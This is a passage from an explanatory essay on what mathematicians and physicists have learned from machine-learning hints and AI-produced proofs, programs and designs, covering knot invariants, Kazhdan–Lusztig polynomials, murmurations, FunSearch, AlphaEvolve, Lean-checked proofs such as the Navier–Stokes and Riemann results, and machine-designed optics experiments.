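$$\text{slope}(K)=\operatorname{Re}\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu}\right)$$

Geometrically, if you leave the meridian at right angles and walk straight across the torus until you reach it again, you have covered one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope. For example, if μ = 1 + *i* and λ = 8, then λ/μ = 4 − 4*i* and the slope is 4.

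When the researchers plotted the signature against the slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. A knot with slope 4 should therefore have a signature of about 2. The researchers first conjectured that the gap could grow only in proportion to the volume:

$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|<c_1\,\text{vol}(K)+c_2$$

Here σ is the signature, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that work for every hyperbolic knot. The conjecture held in several large collections of knots, but the researchers then built counterexamples from braids of a special form. They went back to the other high-scoring inputs and found one that repaired the statement. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves that for some constant *c* and every hyperbolic knot,

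$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

The injectivity radius, inj(*K*), is roughly half the length of the shortest closed path in the space away from the cusp. The theorem allows a gap 1,000 times larger when this radius is 0.1 than when it is 1. Knots that break the first conjecture for larger and larger constants must therefore contain shorter and shorter closed paths.

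The published plots cover knots with up to 16 crossings and random knots that still had 10 to 80 crossings after a program simplified them. Neither a network trained on such knots nor a formula that fits them shows whether rare knots outside the sample follow the same pattern. The mathematicians found the exceptions by trying to construct them.

### Graphs without labels

The second result concerns permutations, the possible orders of a list. Swapping two entries of 123 gives 213, 132 or 321, each with more pairs in the wrong order than 123. The Bruhat graph has a node for each permutation and an arrow for every swap that increases the number of pairs in the wrong order. For three items, it has six nodes and nine arrows. A Bruhat interval consists of all the permutations on paths from one chosen permutation to another.

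Each interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which encodes information that mathematicians need in representation theory. For the interval from 1234 to 3412, it is 1 + *q*. The standard calculation uses the permutations that label the nodes. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently proposed the combinatorial invariance conjecture, that two intervals with the same shape always have the same polynomial, even if their labels differ.

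Patterns are hard for people to find here because the graphs are so large. Nine items already have 362,880 permutations. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled graph. The network stores a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the neighbouring nodes' lists before predicting the coefficients. Its predictions were accurate enough to suggest that the graph's shape contains the information needed to work them out.

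The researchers used attribution to find the part of each graph that mattered most to the predictions. They then put the labels back and counted how often its arrows represented each swap. Swaps involving the first or last item appeared more often than expected, and swaps of adjacent items appeared less often. The network had never received the labels, so the pattern was visible only after the researchers restored them.

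This led the mathematicians to divide each interval in two. For the interval from 123 to 321, one part contains the permutations that start with 3, which are 312 and 321. The other part contains the remaining four. Two arrows enter 312 from outside, from 132 and 213. Together with 123, these three permutations form a square:

| Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 132 and 213 | 312 |

In larger intervals, three such arrows may enter the same permutation, and they must then belong to a cube. More arrows require a hypercube, the equivalent of a cube in higher dimensions. A division that meets this condition is a hypercube decomposition. (The condition applies only to arrows whose starting points are not themselves connected by a path.)

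*Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2021) proves a formula that computes an interval's polynomial from such a decomposition and the polynomials of smaller intervals. But the proof requires a particular decomposition, and finding it requires the labels, for instance to know which permutations start with 3, so the formula doesn't settle the conjecture. The paper also conjectures that the formula gives the right answer for every hypercube decomposition. If so, anyone could compute the polynomial from a decomposition found in the unlabelled graph. Davies and colleagues report that this held for all roughly three million intervals with up to seven items, and for more than 130,000 larger ones.

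### Where the conjecture stands

Other mathematicians have since used hypercube decompositions in their own proofs. In *Combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig R-polynomials of elementary intervals* (2023), Barkley and Gaetz adapted them to prove combinatorial invariance for one class of intervals. In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals* (2024), they proved the hypercube conjecture for intervals that start from the original order, such as 1234. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (2026) calls the approach "very promising".

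A different approach, which did not come from a network, went further on the original conjecture. It divides the paths through an interval into groups called flipclasses. By May 2026, mathematicians had used it to confirm combinatorial invariance for permutation intervals up to length 10, and by September up to length 12. Length here is the increase in the number of pairs in the wrong order from one end of the interval to the other. The conjecture also covers Coxeter groups, a wider family of symmetry groups, and some intervals in those groups have no hypercube decomposition.

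In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, including a claimed proof of the whole conjecture. Specialists are cautious about it. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) leaves open the proof's "eventual status", and *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) says only that the manuscript "claims to prove" the conjecture. Marietti co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent opinions. By contrast, *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls the manuscript a resolution of the conjecture.

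There are good reasons to wait for independent checking. OpenAI has translated many, but not all, of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the untranslated proofs "could have issues". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports nontrivial mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, although their main conclusions still held after correction. Even a correct proof of combinatorial invariance would not establish the stronger claim that the formula works for every hypercube decomposition.

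### Did it take deep learning?

Google DeepMind's *Exploring the beauty of pure mathematics in novel ways* (2021) introduced the work with a story about the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose patterns came to him in dreams. It said that the latest AI techniques had not previously helped produce significant results in pure mathematics. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, disputed the importance of the work within days. His *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) argues that the paper significantly overstates the novelty of its method, and that some press coverage did so "wildly".

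Davis thinks deep learning contributed little to the knot study and that a conventional statistical analysis would probably have been enough. He thinks it contributed much more to the representation theory result, but considers that use similar in kind to what experimental mathematicians have done with computers for decades. He also calls the phrase "guides human intuition" misleading. In his view, the network mainly marks many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying.

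Some simpler statistics might have found the natural slope, but ranking the inputs by their correlation with the signature could have missed it. A knot with μ = 1 + *i* and λ = 8 has slope 4. Its mirror image has the same λ but μ = −1 + *i*, so its slope is −4, and its signature also changes sign. In a collection that included every knot's mirror image, neither λ nor the imaginary part of μ would correlate with the signature. An analyst who ranked the inputs by correlation would therefore keep only the real part of μ, although the slope also depends on the other two.

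A decision tree or a regression that included products of the inputs could have detected the other two. The real part of μ alone might also have led a knot theorist to look at the rest of the cusp. So Davis is probably right that nobody needed a deep network for this result. But these simpler methods are older than deep learning, and *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* found no earlier article connecting the signature with hyperbolic geometry. The procedure may have helped most by letting the mathematicians test an unlikely guess with little effort.

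Davies and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have used computers to discover patterns since the 1960s. Williamson later made a more modest case for the method than DeepMind's announcement had. His *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) argues that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns, deciding where counterexamples might lie and choosing what to calculate next. This is close to Davis's description of what the network does. Williamson and Davis differ more over whether to call it guiding intuition.

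Davis also doubted that the method would work across a wide range of problems. Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence on this with PatternMiner, a system that uses a language model to carry out Davies and colleagues' procedure. The model generates examples, trains small models, examines them, proposes conjectures and looks for counterexamples. PatternMiner produced new results on four of the five problems they tried, which were about permutations and related objects.

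Zeng and colleagues tested whether looking inside a network helps. They gave two language-model agents the predictions of the same small network, and also showed one agent how those predictions changed when they replaced some of the network's internal activations. Each agent then wrote a mathematical rule for choosing swaps in a permutation. The rule based on predictions alone worked for 174 of 249 new pairs of examples, and the rule based on both kinds of evidence worked for 214. This is the sort of evidence that the original study lacked, although the comparison involved only one rule of each kind and the learners were not people.

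Other results from PatternMiner support Davis. On the Kazhdan–Lusztig problem, the best simple models failed on a withheld example, and the new results came from computation and algebra. In several other cases, examining the small models produced only known facts or patterns that nobody could turn into a concise conjecture.

### Murmurations

Work on elliptic curves shows that a network can help reveal a useful pattern even when nobody interprets its internal workings. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*. Mathematicians want to know how many of these solutions are fractions or whole numbers, which the curve's rank measures. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many such solutions, while a higher rank means that more independent solutions are needed to generate the rest.

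The same equation can be solved using only remainders after division by a prime *p*. Typically there are about *p* solutions, and the number $a_p$ records the difference:

$$a_p=p-\text{number of solutions}$$

For *p* = 5, the equation above has seven solutions, so $a_5$ = 5 − 7 = −2. Two of the solutions have *x* = 2. Here *x*³ − *x* is 6, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5, and the squares of *y* = 1 and *y* = 4 also leave remainder 1.

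Researchers had trained programs to predict a curve's rank from a list of these numbers. According to *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026), the programs did so surprisingly well, which led He, Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov to ask in 2022 how the numbers depend on rank. They collected curves with similar conductors, a whole number that measures a curve's arithmetic complexity. For each rank *r* they computed the average

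$$A_r(p)=\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{E\in F_r}a_p(E)$$

where $F_r$ is the set of curves with that rank, and plotted it for one prime after another.

The averages on the plot rose and fell in waves, and the waves for ranks 0 and 1 repeatedly crossed. The researchers named this pattern murmurations, after the shifting shapes of a flock of starlings. Mathematicians already expected curves of higher rank to have more solutions for a typical prime, and therefore a lower $a_p$, but that alone might suggest a rank 1 line that stays below the rank 0 line.

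The waves can be seen only by averaging many curves, just as backgammon rollouts reveal effects that can't be seen in individual games. Near *p* = 10,000, $a_p$ varies from curve to curve with a standard deviation of about 100, and averaging 10,000 curves reduces this noise to about 1. Computing the average takes only addition and division, so anyone with a database of elliptic curves could have plotted it earlier.

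Mathematicians soon found similar waves in other families of objects and proved that some of them are real. Nina Zubrilina proved that murmurations exist for a large family of modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions (Martin, 2025, *Variations on murmurations*). Every elliptic curve corresponds to a modular form, but most modular forms do not come from elliptic curves. An average over all the modular forms therefore doesn't determine the average over the few that come from elliptic curves.

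For elliptic curves themselves, Alex Cowan derived a form of murmurations in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024), but his result depends on unproved conjectures. He also sorted the curves by height, which measures the size of the coefficients in the equation, instead of by conductor. *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* says that nobody has yet proved an explicit formula for the waves of elliptic curves, the pattern that started the subject.

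### What the mathematicians learned from the networks

In each case, machine learning helped mathematicians decide where to look, and they formed the concept themselves. The knot network pointed to three numbers, and the mathematicians divided one by another and recognised the result as a slope. The other network's predictions drew attention to certain swaps, and mathematicians then worked out the hypercube decomposition. The programs that predicted rank showed that the $a_p$ contain information about it, and people decided to plot the averages.

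The knot network may have computed something like the natural slope internally, but high scores for three inputs do not show this, because many formulas use the same three numbers. A mistake about what the network had learned would matter less here than in medicine, where pathologists might rely on the wrong feature. The theorem about knots is true whether or not the network used the natural slope, so we can't infer from the proof how the network made its predictions.

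The hints were useful because the people who received them were specialists. A list of three high-scoring inputs means little to someone who doesn't know that they describe the sides of a parallelogram. Schut and colleagues went further and extracted whole concepts from AlphaZero, but their grandmasters had only about four new puzzles on which to test each one. The mathematicians could test their ideas on thousands of new knots and eventually prove a corrected version.

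Once people had stated the concepts, others could learn them without the networks. Barkley and Gaetz read the definition of a hypercube decomposition, changed it to suit their problem and used it to prove a new result. This is stronger evidence of learning than a high score on a set of puzzles, but they learned the concept from other mathematicians rather than directly from a machine.

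## Learning from finished machine proofs, programs and designs

Some machines now produce a whole solution rather than a hint about where to look. The solution might be a program that constructs a record-breaking object, a complete proof, or the plan for an experiment. People can use it once it has passed the right checks, but to learn from it they have to find the idea behind it, which may not be stated anywhere.

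### Programs that build mathematical objects

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs that construct solutions. A language model writes a short program, an evaluator runs it and scores the result, and the best programs go into the next prompt as examples to improve on.

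One problem they tried concerns cap sets. It uses lists of *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if their entries at every position are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of these lists that contains no line. One cap set consists of every list that has only 0s and 1s. Three entries chosen from 0 and 1 can't all be different, so three of these lists could form a line only if they were identical. This construction works for any *n* and gives 2ⁿ lists, or 256 when *n* is 8.

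Mathematicians had already found a cap set of 496 lists for *n* = 8, and FunSearch found one of 512. The language model wrote a function that gave each list a priority. A fixed routine then went through the lists in order of priority and kept each one that did not complete a line. The researchers therefore had a larger cap set and a short program that produced it.

Reading the code was most useful in a related search for admissible sets, which mathematicians use as building blocks for cap sets with much longer lists. In a program for lists of 12 entries, the researchers noticed that the entries fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged. Three entries can be filled in 27 ways, but only 11 if rotations count as the same. A search that respects this symmetry therefore has to consider at most 11⁴ = 14,641 families of lists related by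 rotation, compared with 3¹² = 531,441 separate lists.

The researchers then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry and found better building blocks for longer lists. These improved the lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow. If the largest one has roughly *c*ⁿ lists for large *n*, the rule with 0s and 1s shows that *c* is at least 2, and the new building blocks raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The improvement is small, since *c* could still be as high as about 2.756, but people made it by using an idea from one machine solution to find others.

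AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method from single functions to whole programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on those results in several.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed one of its constructions further. The problem concerns Nikodym sets in a space with *d* dimensions, where each coordinate has *q* possible values. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. The aim is to make the set small, so mathematicians start with the whole space and delete as many points as they can.

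AlphaEvolve deleted points that lay on algebraic surfaces, which are the solutions of polynomial equations. The advantage is easiest to see with quadratic surfaces, a family that includes spheres. Each contains about *q*ᵈ⁻¹ points. Suppose that someone deletes *k* of these surfaces, or the same number of points scattered at random. The chance that a typical line loses nothing is about

$$2^{-k}\ \text{ for surfaces},\qquad e^{-k}\ \text{ for scattered points}$$

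A line usually meets a quadratic surface in two points or none, about equally often, which explains the factor of ½ for each surface. With *k* = 10, about one line in 1,000 stays intact when the surfaces are deleted, but only one in 22,000 does when the scattered points are deleted. Deleting surfaces concentrates the damage on fewer lines, so more points can be deleted before some point has no intact line left.

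Tao combined surfaces with random deletion in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025). In three dimensions, this raises the number of deleted points from about 2*q*² ln *q* to about 2.44*q*² ln *q*. He wrote the final proofs himself but credited AlphaEvolve and Deep Think, a reasoning model from Google, with inspiring the construction. His version works in three or more dimensions.

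Another AlphaEvolve result has been much harder to learn from. The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the record was 592, from a highly symmetric construction, until AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. Its output was a list of 593 points with long whole-number coordinates. A computer can confirm this arrangement from the distances between all 175,528 pairs of points, but those distances don't give a reader a rule for building it or a hint about where a 594th sphere might go.

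### A counterexample that fits in a post

Even a very short solution may not show how it was found. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and credited Anthropic's model Fable 5 with helping to find it. According to Teknofilo's *Mientras España ganaba el Mundial, una IA resolvió una conjetura matemática* (2026), the post had 216 characters, and mathematicians were still waiting for a full account of the discovery.

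The conjecture is about maps that take several numbers and return the same quantity of numbers, using only polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space near each point. If this is never zero, the map can be undone near any given point, as Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains. The conjecture said that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the whole map at once. Alpöge posted the map

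$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends three points, (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−¼, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

Anyone comfortable with algebra can check this with a pencil and, with some patience, find part of the reason. Changing the signs of *x* and *y* leaves the first output unchanged and changes the signs of the other two. If those two outputs are zero, the sign change gives a different point with the same output, unless *x* and *y* are both zero. The second and third points above are related in this way, so each can be found from the other.

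This symmetry explains the collision but not the constant determinant, which is harder to arrange. Many maps with the same symmetry have determinants that vary from point to point. To build another counterexample, a reader still needs to know how to choose the coefficients, and checking the counterexample in the post does not show how.

### What a formal check covers

Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof, lets mathematicians accept proofs that nobody can follow in full. Mathematicians needed such checks before AI wrote proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres but could not certify all of it, so he sought a computer check.

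A correct proof can still teach very little. For example, *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. One proof tries each possible remainder when *n* is divided by 6. The values for 0 to 5 are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all of which are divisible by 6, and every other whole number behaves like one of these. Another proof writes

$$n^3-n=(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$$

The second proof uses the fact that among three consecutive whole numbers, one is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so their product is divisible by 6. Lean accepts both proofs, but only the second helps a reader see that the product of four consecutive numbers is always divisible by 24. In Schut and colleagues' terms, the second proof contains a concept because it helps with a new case.

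Mathematicians could once assume that whoever proved a difficult theorem understood something new. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes proofs as a proxy for understanding that loses its value when machines can produce proofs without understanding. He proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well as proofs. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, so an answer without an explanation is less useful than it looks.

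Sometimes a bare answer is useful, though. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is an example. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed it in 2008 to explain when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. It concerns a polynomial *f* of degree *d* whose inputs are bits and whose value lies between 0 and 1. In symbols, there is a constant *C* such that

$$\max_i\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(f(x)-f(x^{(i)})\big)^2\right]\ \ge\ \left(\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{d}\right)^{C}$$

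where $x^{(i)}$ is the input *x* with its *i*th bit flipped. If the value of a low-degree polynomial varies substantially, at least one bit must have a noticeable effect on it. The chance that a quantum program answers "yes" after looking at its input *T* times is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary program could therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those that remain, and continue until little uncertainty is left. On random inputs, it would need only moderately more looks than the quantum program.

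On November 6, 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the conjecture. Its research system had found the proof within three days using an unreleased Anthropic model. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies the model as Fable 5.2 and reports that Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it. David Turturean, who built the research system, calls the theorem a negative result that lets researchers stop pursuing one approach, and they can do so without following the proof.

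The proof may also contain a reusable idea. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), its key step is a new inequality, which the model derived by pairing up binary inputs using determinants. If specialists can state the inequality separately, they can apply it to other problems more easily than an argument they can only accept whole. The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, which gives specialists a starting point for studying it. Physical Superintelligence showed the proof to several specialists before publishing it.

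The Lean check has limits here too, and Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) lists several. Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture. No machine checked the accompanying article, one of its theorems depends on a result that nobody has formalised, and the work had not been peer reviewed.

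The wording of a theorem matters because Lean accepts pointless theorems as readily as important ones. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a square number" is true because there are no such primes. An error in translating a conjecture into Lean can make it true in the same empty way. Checking the statement takes much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem.

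Machines now produce proofs much faster than specialists can study them. In October, OpenAI released a collection of 722 manuscripts, which Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, describes as more than 350 findings. Mathematicians also use Lean to claim a theorem before they have explained it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on the theory of computing, compares this to a time-stamp.

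Experts can accept a machine's proof before reading it. When Henry Yuen first wrote about an earlier OpenAI proof, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he had not had time to look at it, but he presumed it was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean version. The proof addressed whether two players who share quantum entanglement become exponentially less likely to win every round as they play more copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen had proved that their chances fall, but only at a slower, polynomial rate, and he had always meant to return to the question.

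### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The best-known machine proof of 2026 concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If *u* is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, *p* its pressure and *ν* its viscosity, then

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\,\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0$$

where *f* is an outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that it stops being smooth after a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On September 8, OpenAI claimed in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can.

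Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that OpenAI's result is for a fluid with an outside force. The official statement of the prize problem accepts a breakdown under a smooth force as a solution. The result did not answer the separate question of whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force.

OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to produce the 166-page paper, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Mathematicians in the article generally accepted the result because the Lean code had passed its check, but they were much less happy with the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve study, complained that the paper did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. Readers need that distinction to find an idea in the proof, although Lean can check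 the proof without it.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does prove a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore still has good support, but a mathematician who studies the paper to learn how the proof works is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

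Human-led work on related equations has been easier to explain. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, used AI heavily to prove that solutions of the Euler equations, which are the equations above without viscosity, can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Tao by phone, and Tao (2026) summarised the strategy in a short post.

The proof starts with a smooth flow and adds small ripples in a limited region. The larger flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, while the ripples have almost no effect on the larger flow. At the right time before the blowup, the mathematicians add a layer of finer ripples, which the first ripples amplify in turn. Because each layer has so little effect on the flow that amplifies it, it can grow in a flow that is nearly known in advance.

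Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this strategy earlier, with a less smooth outside force. Tao says he learned from the new proof that their approach can work even with a smooth force. This is a valuable lesson for specialists but hardly an alien concept, since they already knew the idea and just didn't know how far it would go.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. In the same announcement, they and Matei Coiculescu presented one for the Euler equations, also unforced. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the results by how well people have "digested" them. The Euler proof is readable. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable and its strategy is broadly clear, but the paper still needs to be rewritten properly.

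Its strategy is to find a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. With *t* = 0 as the moment of the blowup, such a flow satisfies

$$u(x,t)=\lambda\,u(\lambda x,\lambda^2t)\qquad (t<0)$$

for some number *λ* greater than 1. If *λ* = 2, each repetition is half as wide and twice as fast as the one before and lasts a quarter as long. If the first lasts one second, the whole infinite series takes

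$$1+\frac14+\frac1{16}+\cdots=\frac43$$

seconds, by which time the speed has grown without limit. A computer first finds a flow that almost satisfies the equations. The proof then has to show that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao describes this as one of the routes by which mathematicians had expected to reach the result, so here too people can recognise the plan even before they have mastered the details.

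The new proof came with Lean code, as the September result had. But soon after the announcement, nobody outside the team had checked the claim, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### From 17 million lines to 15 steps

Tao placed the third November result last because it consisted only of Lean code. Alpöge had used an internal AI model to produce a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie. If true, it limits how far the number of primes can differ from its usual estimate. Mathematicians have proved many published theorems only by assuming it. If the proof is right, these theorems no longer depend on an unproven assumption, whether or not anyone understands the code.

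The Lean code for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17.4 million lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that two organisations specialising in Lean publicly confirmed the formal statement and the proof on November 21. Four days later, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and colleagues, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines.

They also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest proof was evidently not the easiest to follow. Removing repetition helps a reader, but so does naming an intermediate result or spelling out a step that a computer can fill in.

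Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. He found that it connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and with theta functions, which are infinite sums that number theorists use in many other problems. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. As a simple example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −999 and 999 must be zero. The proof gets its bounds from a far more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size.

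Rubinstein's account is a much better lesson than the code, because a number theorist can use it to ask where else the same conflict might arise. On November 29, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. An independent check confirmed that the new code passes, but the code relies on three outside assumptions that somebody still has to compare with the published theorems. If the extension holds, the method works beyond its original problem, but that would not show how much of the work the people involved could have done without their machines.

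Two longer explanations, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also appeared. AI wrote a substantial part of both, and nobody had completed an independent human review by the end of November. An AI-written explanation could describe the proof wrongly even when the Lean code is correct. Readers can reduce that risk by tracing each explained step back to the code, which both texts allow.

Machine-written code can also contain useful results that nobody asked for. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a mathematician describes 1.2 million lines of Lean that an OpenAI model generated over three weeks while formalising a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Some of the code was "horrible", but it included proofs of difficult theorems in number theory that had seemed too hard to formalise a year earlier. Other people can reuse those theorems even if they learn nothing from the counterexample.

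### A principle from an optics experiment

In 2016, Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna introduced Melvin, a program to design quantum physics experiments. It combined lasers, crystals, mirrors and other parts at random, simulated each arrangement, and kept those that produced a desired quantum state. Dharna and colleagues report that physicists initially dismissed some machine-designed experiments as impossible but later validated them.

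Several of Melvin's designs relied on a trick that its developers had not expected. Krenn, Armin Hochrainer, Mayukh Lahiri and Anton Zeilinger worked out the principle in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2017). The trick uses crystals that occasionally turn one photon of laser light into a pair of new photons. In one setup, three such crystals sit in a row so that pairs from all three leave along exactly the same two paths. Plates between the crystals add 1 to a property of each photon passing through, such as how much its light wave twists.

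A pair from the last crystal passes no more plates and arrives as (0, 0). A pair from the middle crystal arrives as (1, 1), and a pair from the first as (2, 2). The laser is weak enough that usually no more than one pair appears at a time. If nothing in the experiment reveals which crystal produced the pair, quantum mechanics combines the possibilities:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big(|0,0\rangle+|1,1\rangle+|2,2\rangle\Big)$$

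The two photons are now entangled. Measuring either one gives 0, 1 or 2 at random, and measuring the other always gives the same number. A fourth crystal adds the term |3,3⟩ to the state. A physicist who understands this can design the larger experiment without Melvin, and can change the plates to produce other states.

Part of the idea dates from 1991, when Leonard Mandel's group overlapped the paths of photons from two crystals in a famous interference experiment. Physicists had not realised that they could use the same overlap as a general way to create entanglement. Schut and colleagues count new connections of this kind between familiar ideas as machine-unique knowledge.

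Computer-designed gravitational-wave detectors have been harder to understand. These detectors use lasers and mirrors to measure tiny distortions of space. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2025), Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari searched for new arrangements of the parts and found many that outperform a leading human design in simulation. They published 50 of them as a "zoo" for other scientists to study. After much work, the researchers can explain some of the designs but do not yet understand others. One that they can explain uses a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier.

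The designs came from adjusting many settings at once. A blueprint looks the same whether a mirror in it is essential or does almost nothing. Physicists can remove a part and rerun the simulation, but this fails when either of two parts can do the same job alone. According to 72news.ru, Krenn hopes for tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces, and AI models might themselves be such tools.

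He and other researchers have also tried to get more readable output from the start. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Sören Arlt and colleagues trained a model to write a program for a whole family of experiments. The program takes a size *N* and returns the design for that size. Given only the quantum states for the first few sizes, the model has to find a construction that also works for larger ones. The researchers recovered some known rules and found others that were not in the literature.

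Like "add another crystal", a loop in such a program shows which part of the design repeats and what changes each time. Researchers can also test the program on sizes not used in the search. But the method works only if the solutions form a family, and it may find nothing when each size needs a different trick.

### Which ideas people could recover

People recovered ideas most easily when they could see how one solution led to others. FunSearch's symmetry led to sets for longer lists, quadratic surfaces work for Nikodym sets in three or more dimensions, and path identity works for any number of crystals. The list of 593 spheres, however, does not lead to another solution. Shortness alone helps much less. The Jacobian counterexample is shorter than any of the programs, but most readers still find its coefficients mysterious.

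The learner's knowledge mattered as well. Tao could recognise the strategy of the Euler proof because it extended work he already knew, and he could ask Buckmaster about it. He sees a similar advantage in the Riemann proof, which at least has a human author to help explain it. People can't rely on AlphaEvolve to explain accurately how it chose where to place a particular sphere.

These cases are good evidence that people can learn from some finished solutions. The mathematicians and physicists stated the ideas and used several of them on new problems. But there was no comparison group, and in some cases the experts might have soon reached the same idea anyway. For example, mathematicians were already getting close to a Navier–Stokes blowup before the machines completed the work.

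A success rate also can't be calculated from the published cases. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising. Georgiev and colleagues were more systematic, listing all 67 problems and reporting AlphaEvolve's result on each, but a better score doesn't show that anybody learned an idea. In September, OpenAI tried its model on every open Millennium problem and a few others. NPR reports that the effort used about 300 billion tokens, only 130 billion of them on the Navier–Stokes search.

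Some claimed results have not been available to learn from. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be sure it was correct before releasing it, Hindustan Times reports.

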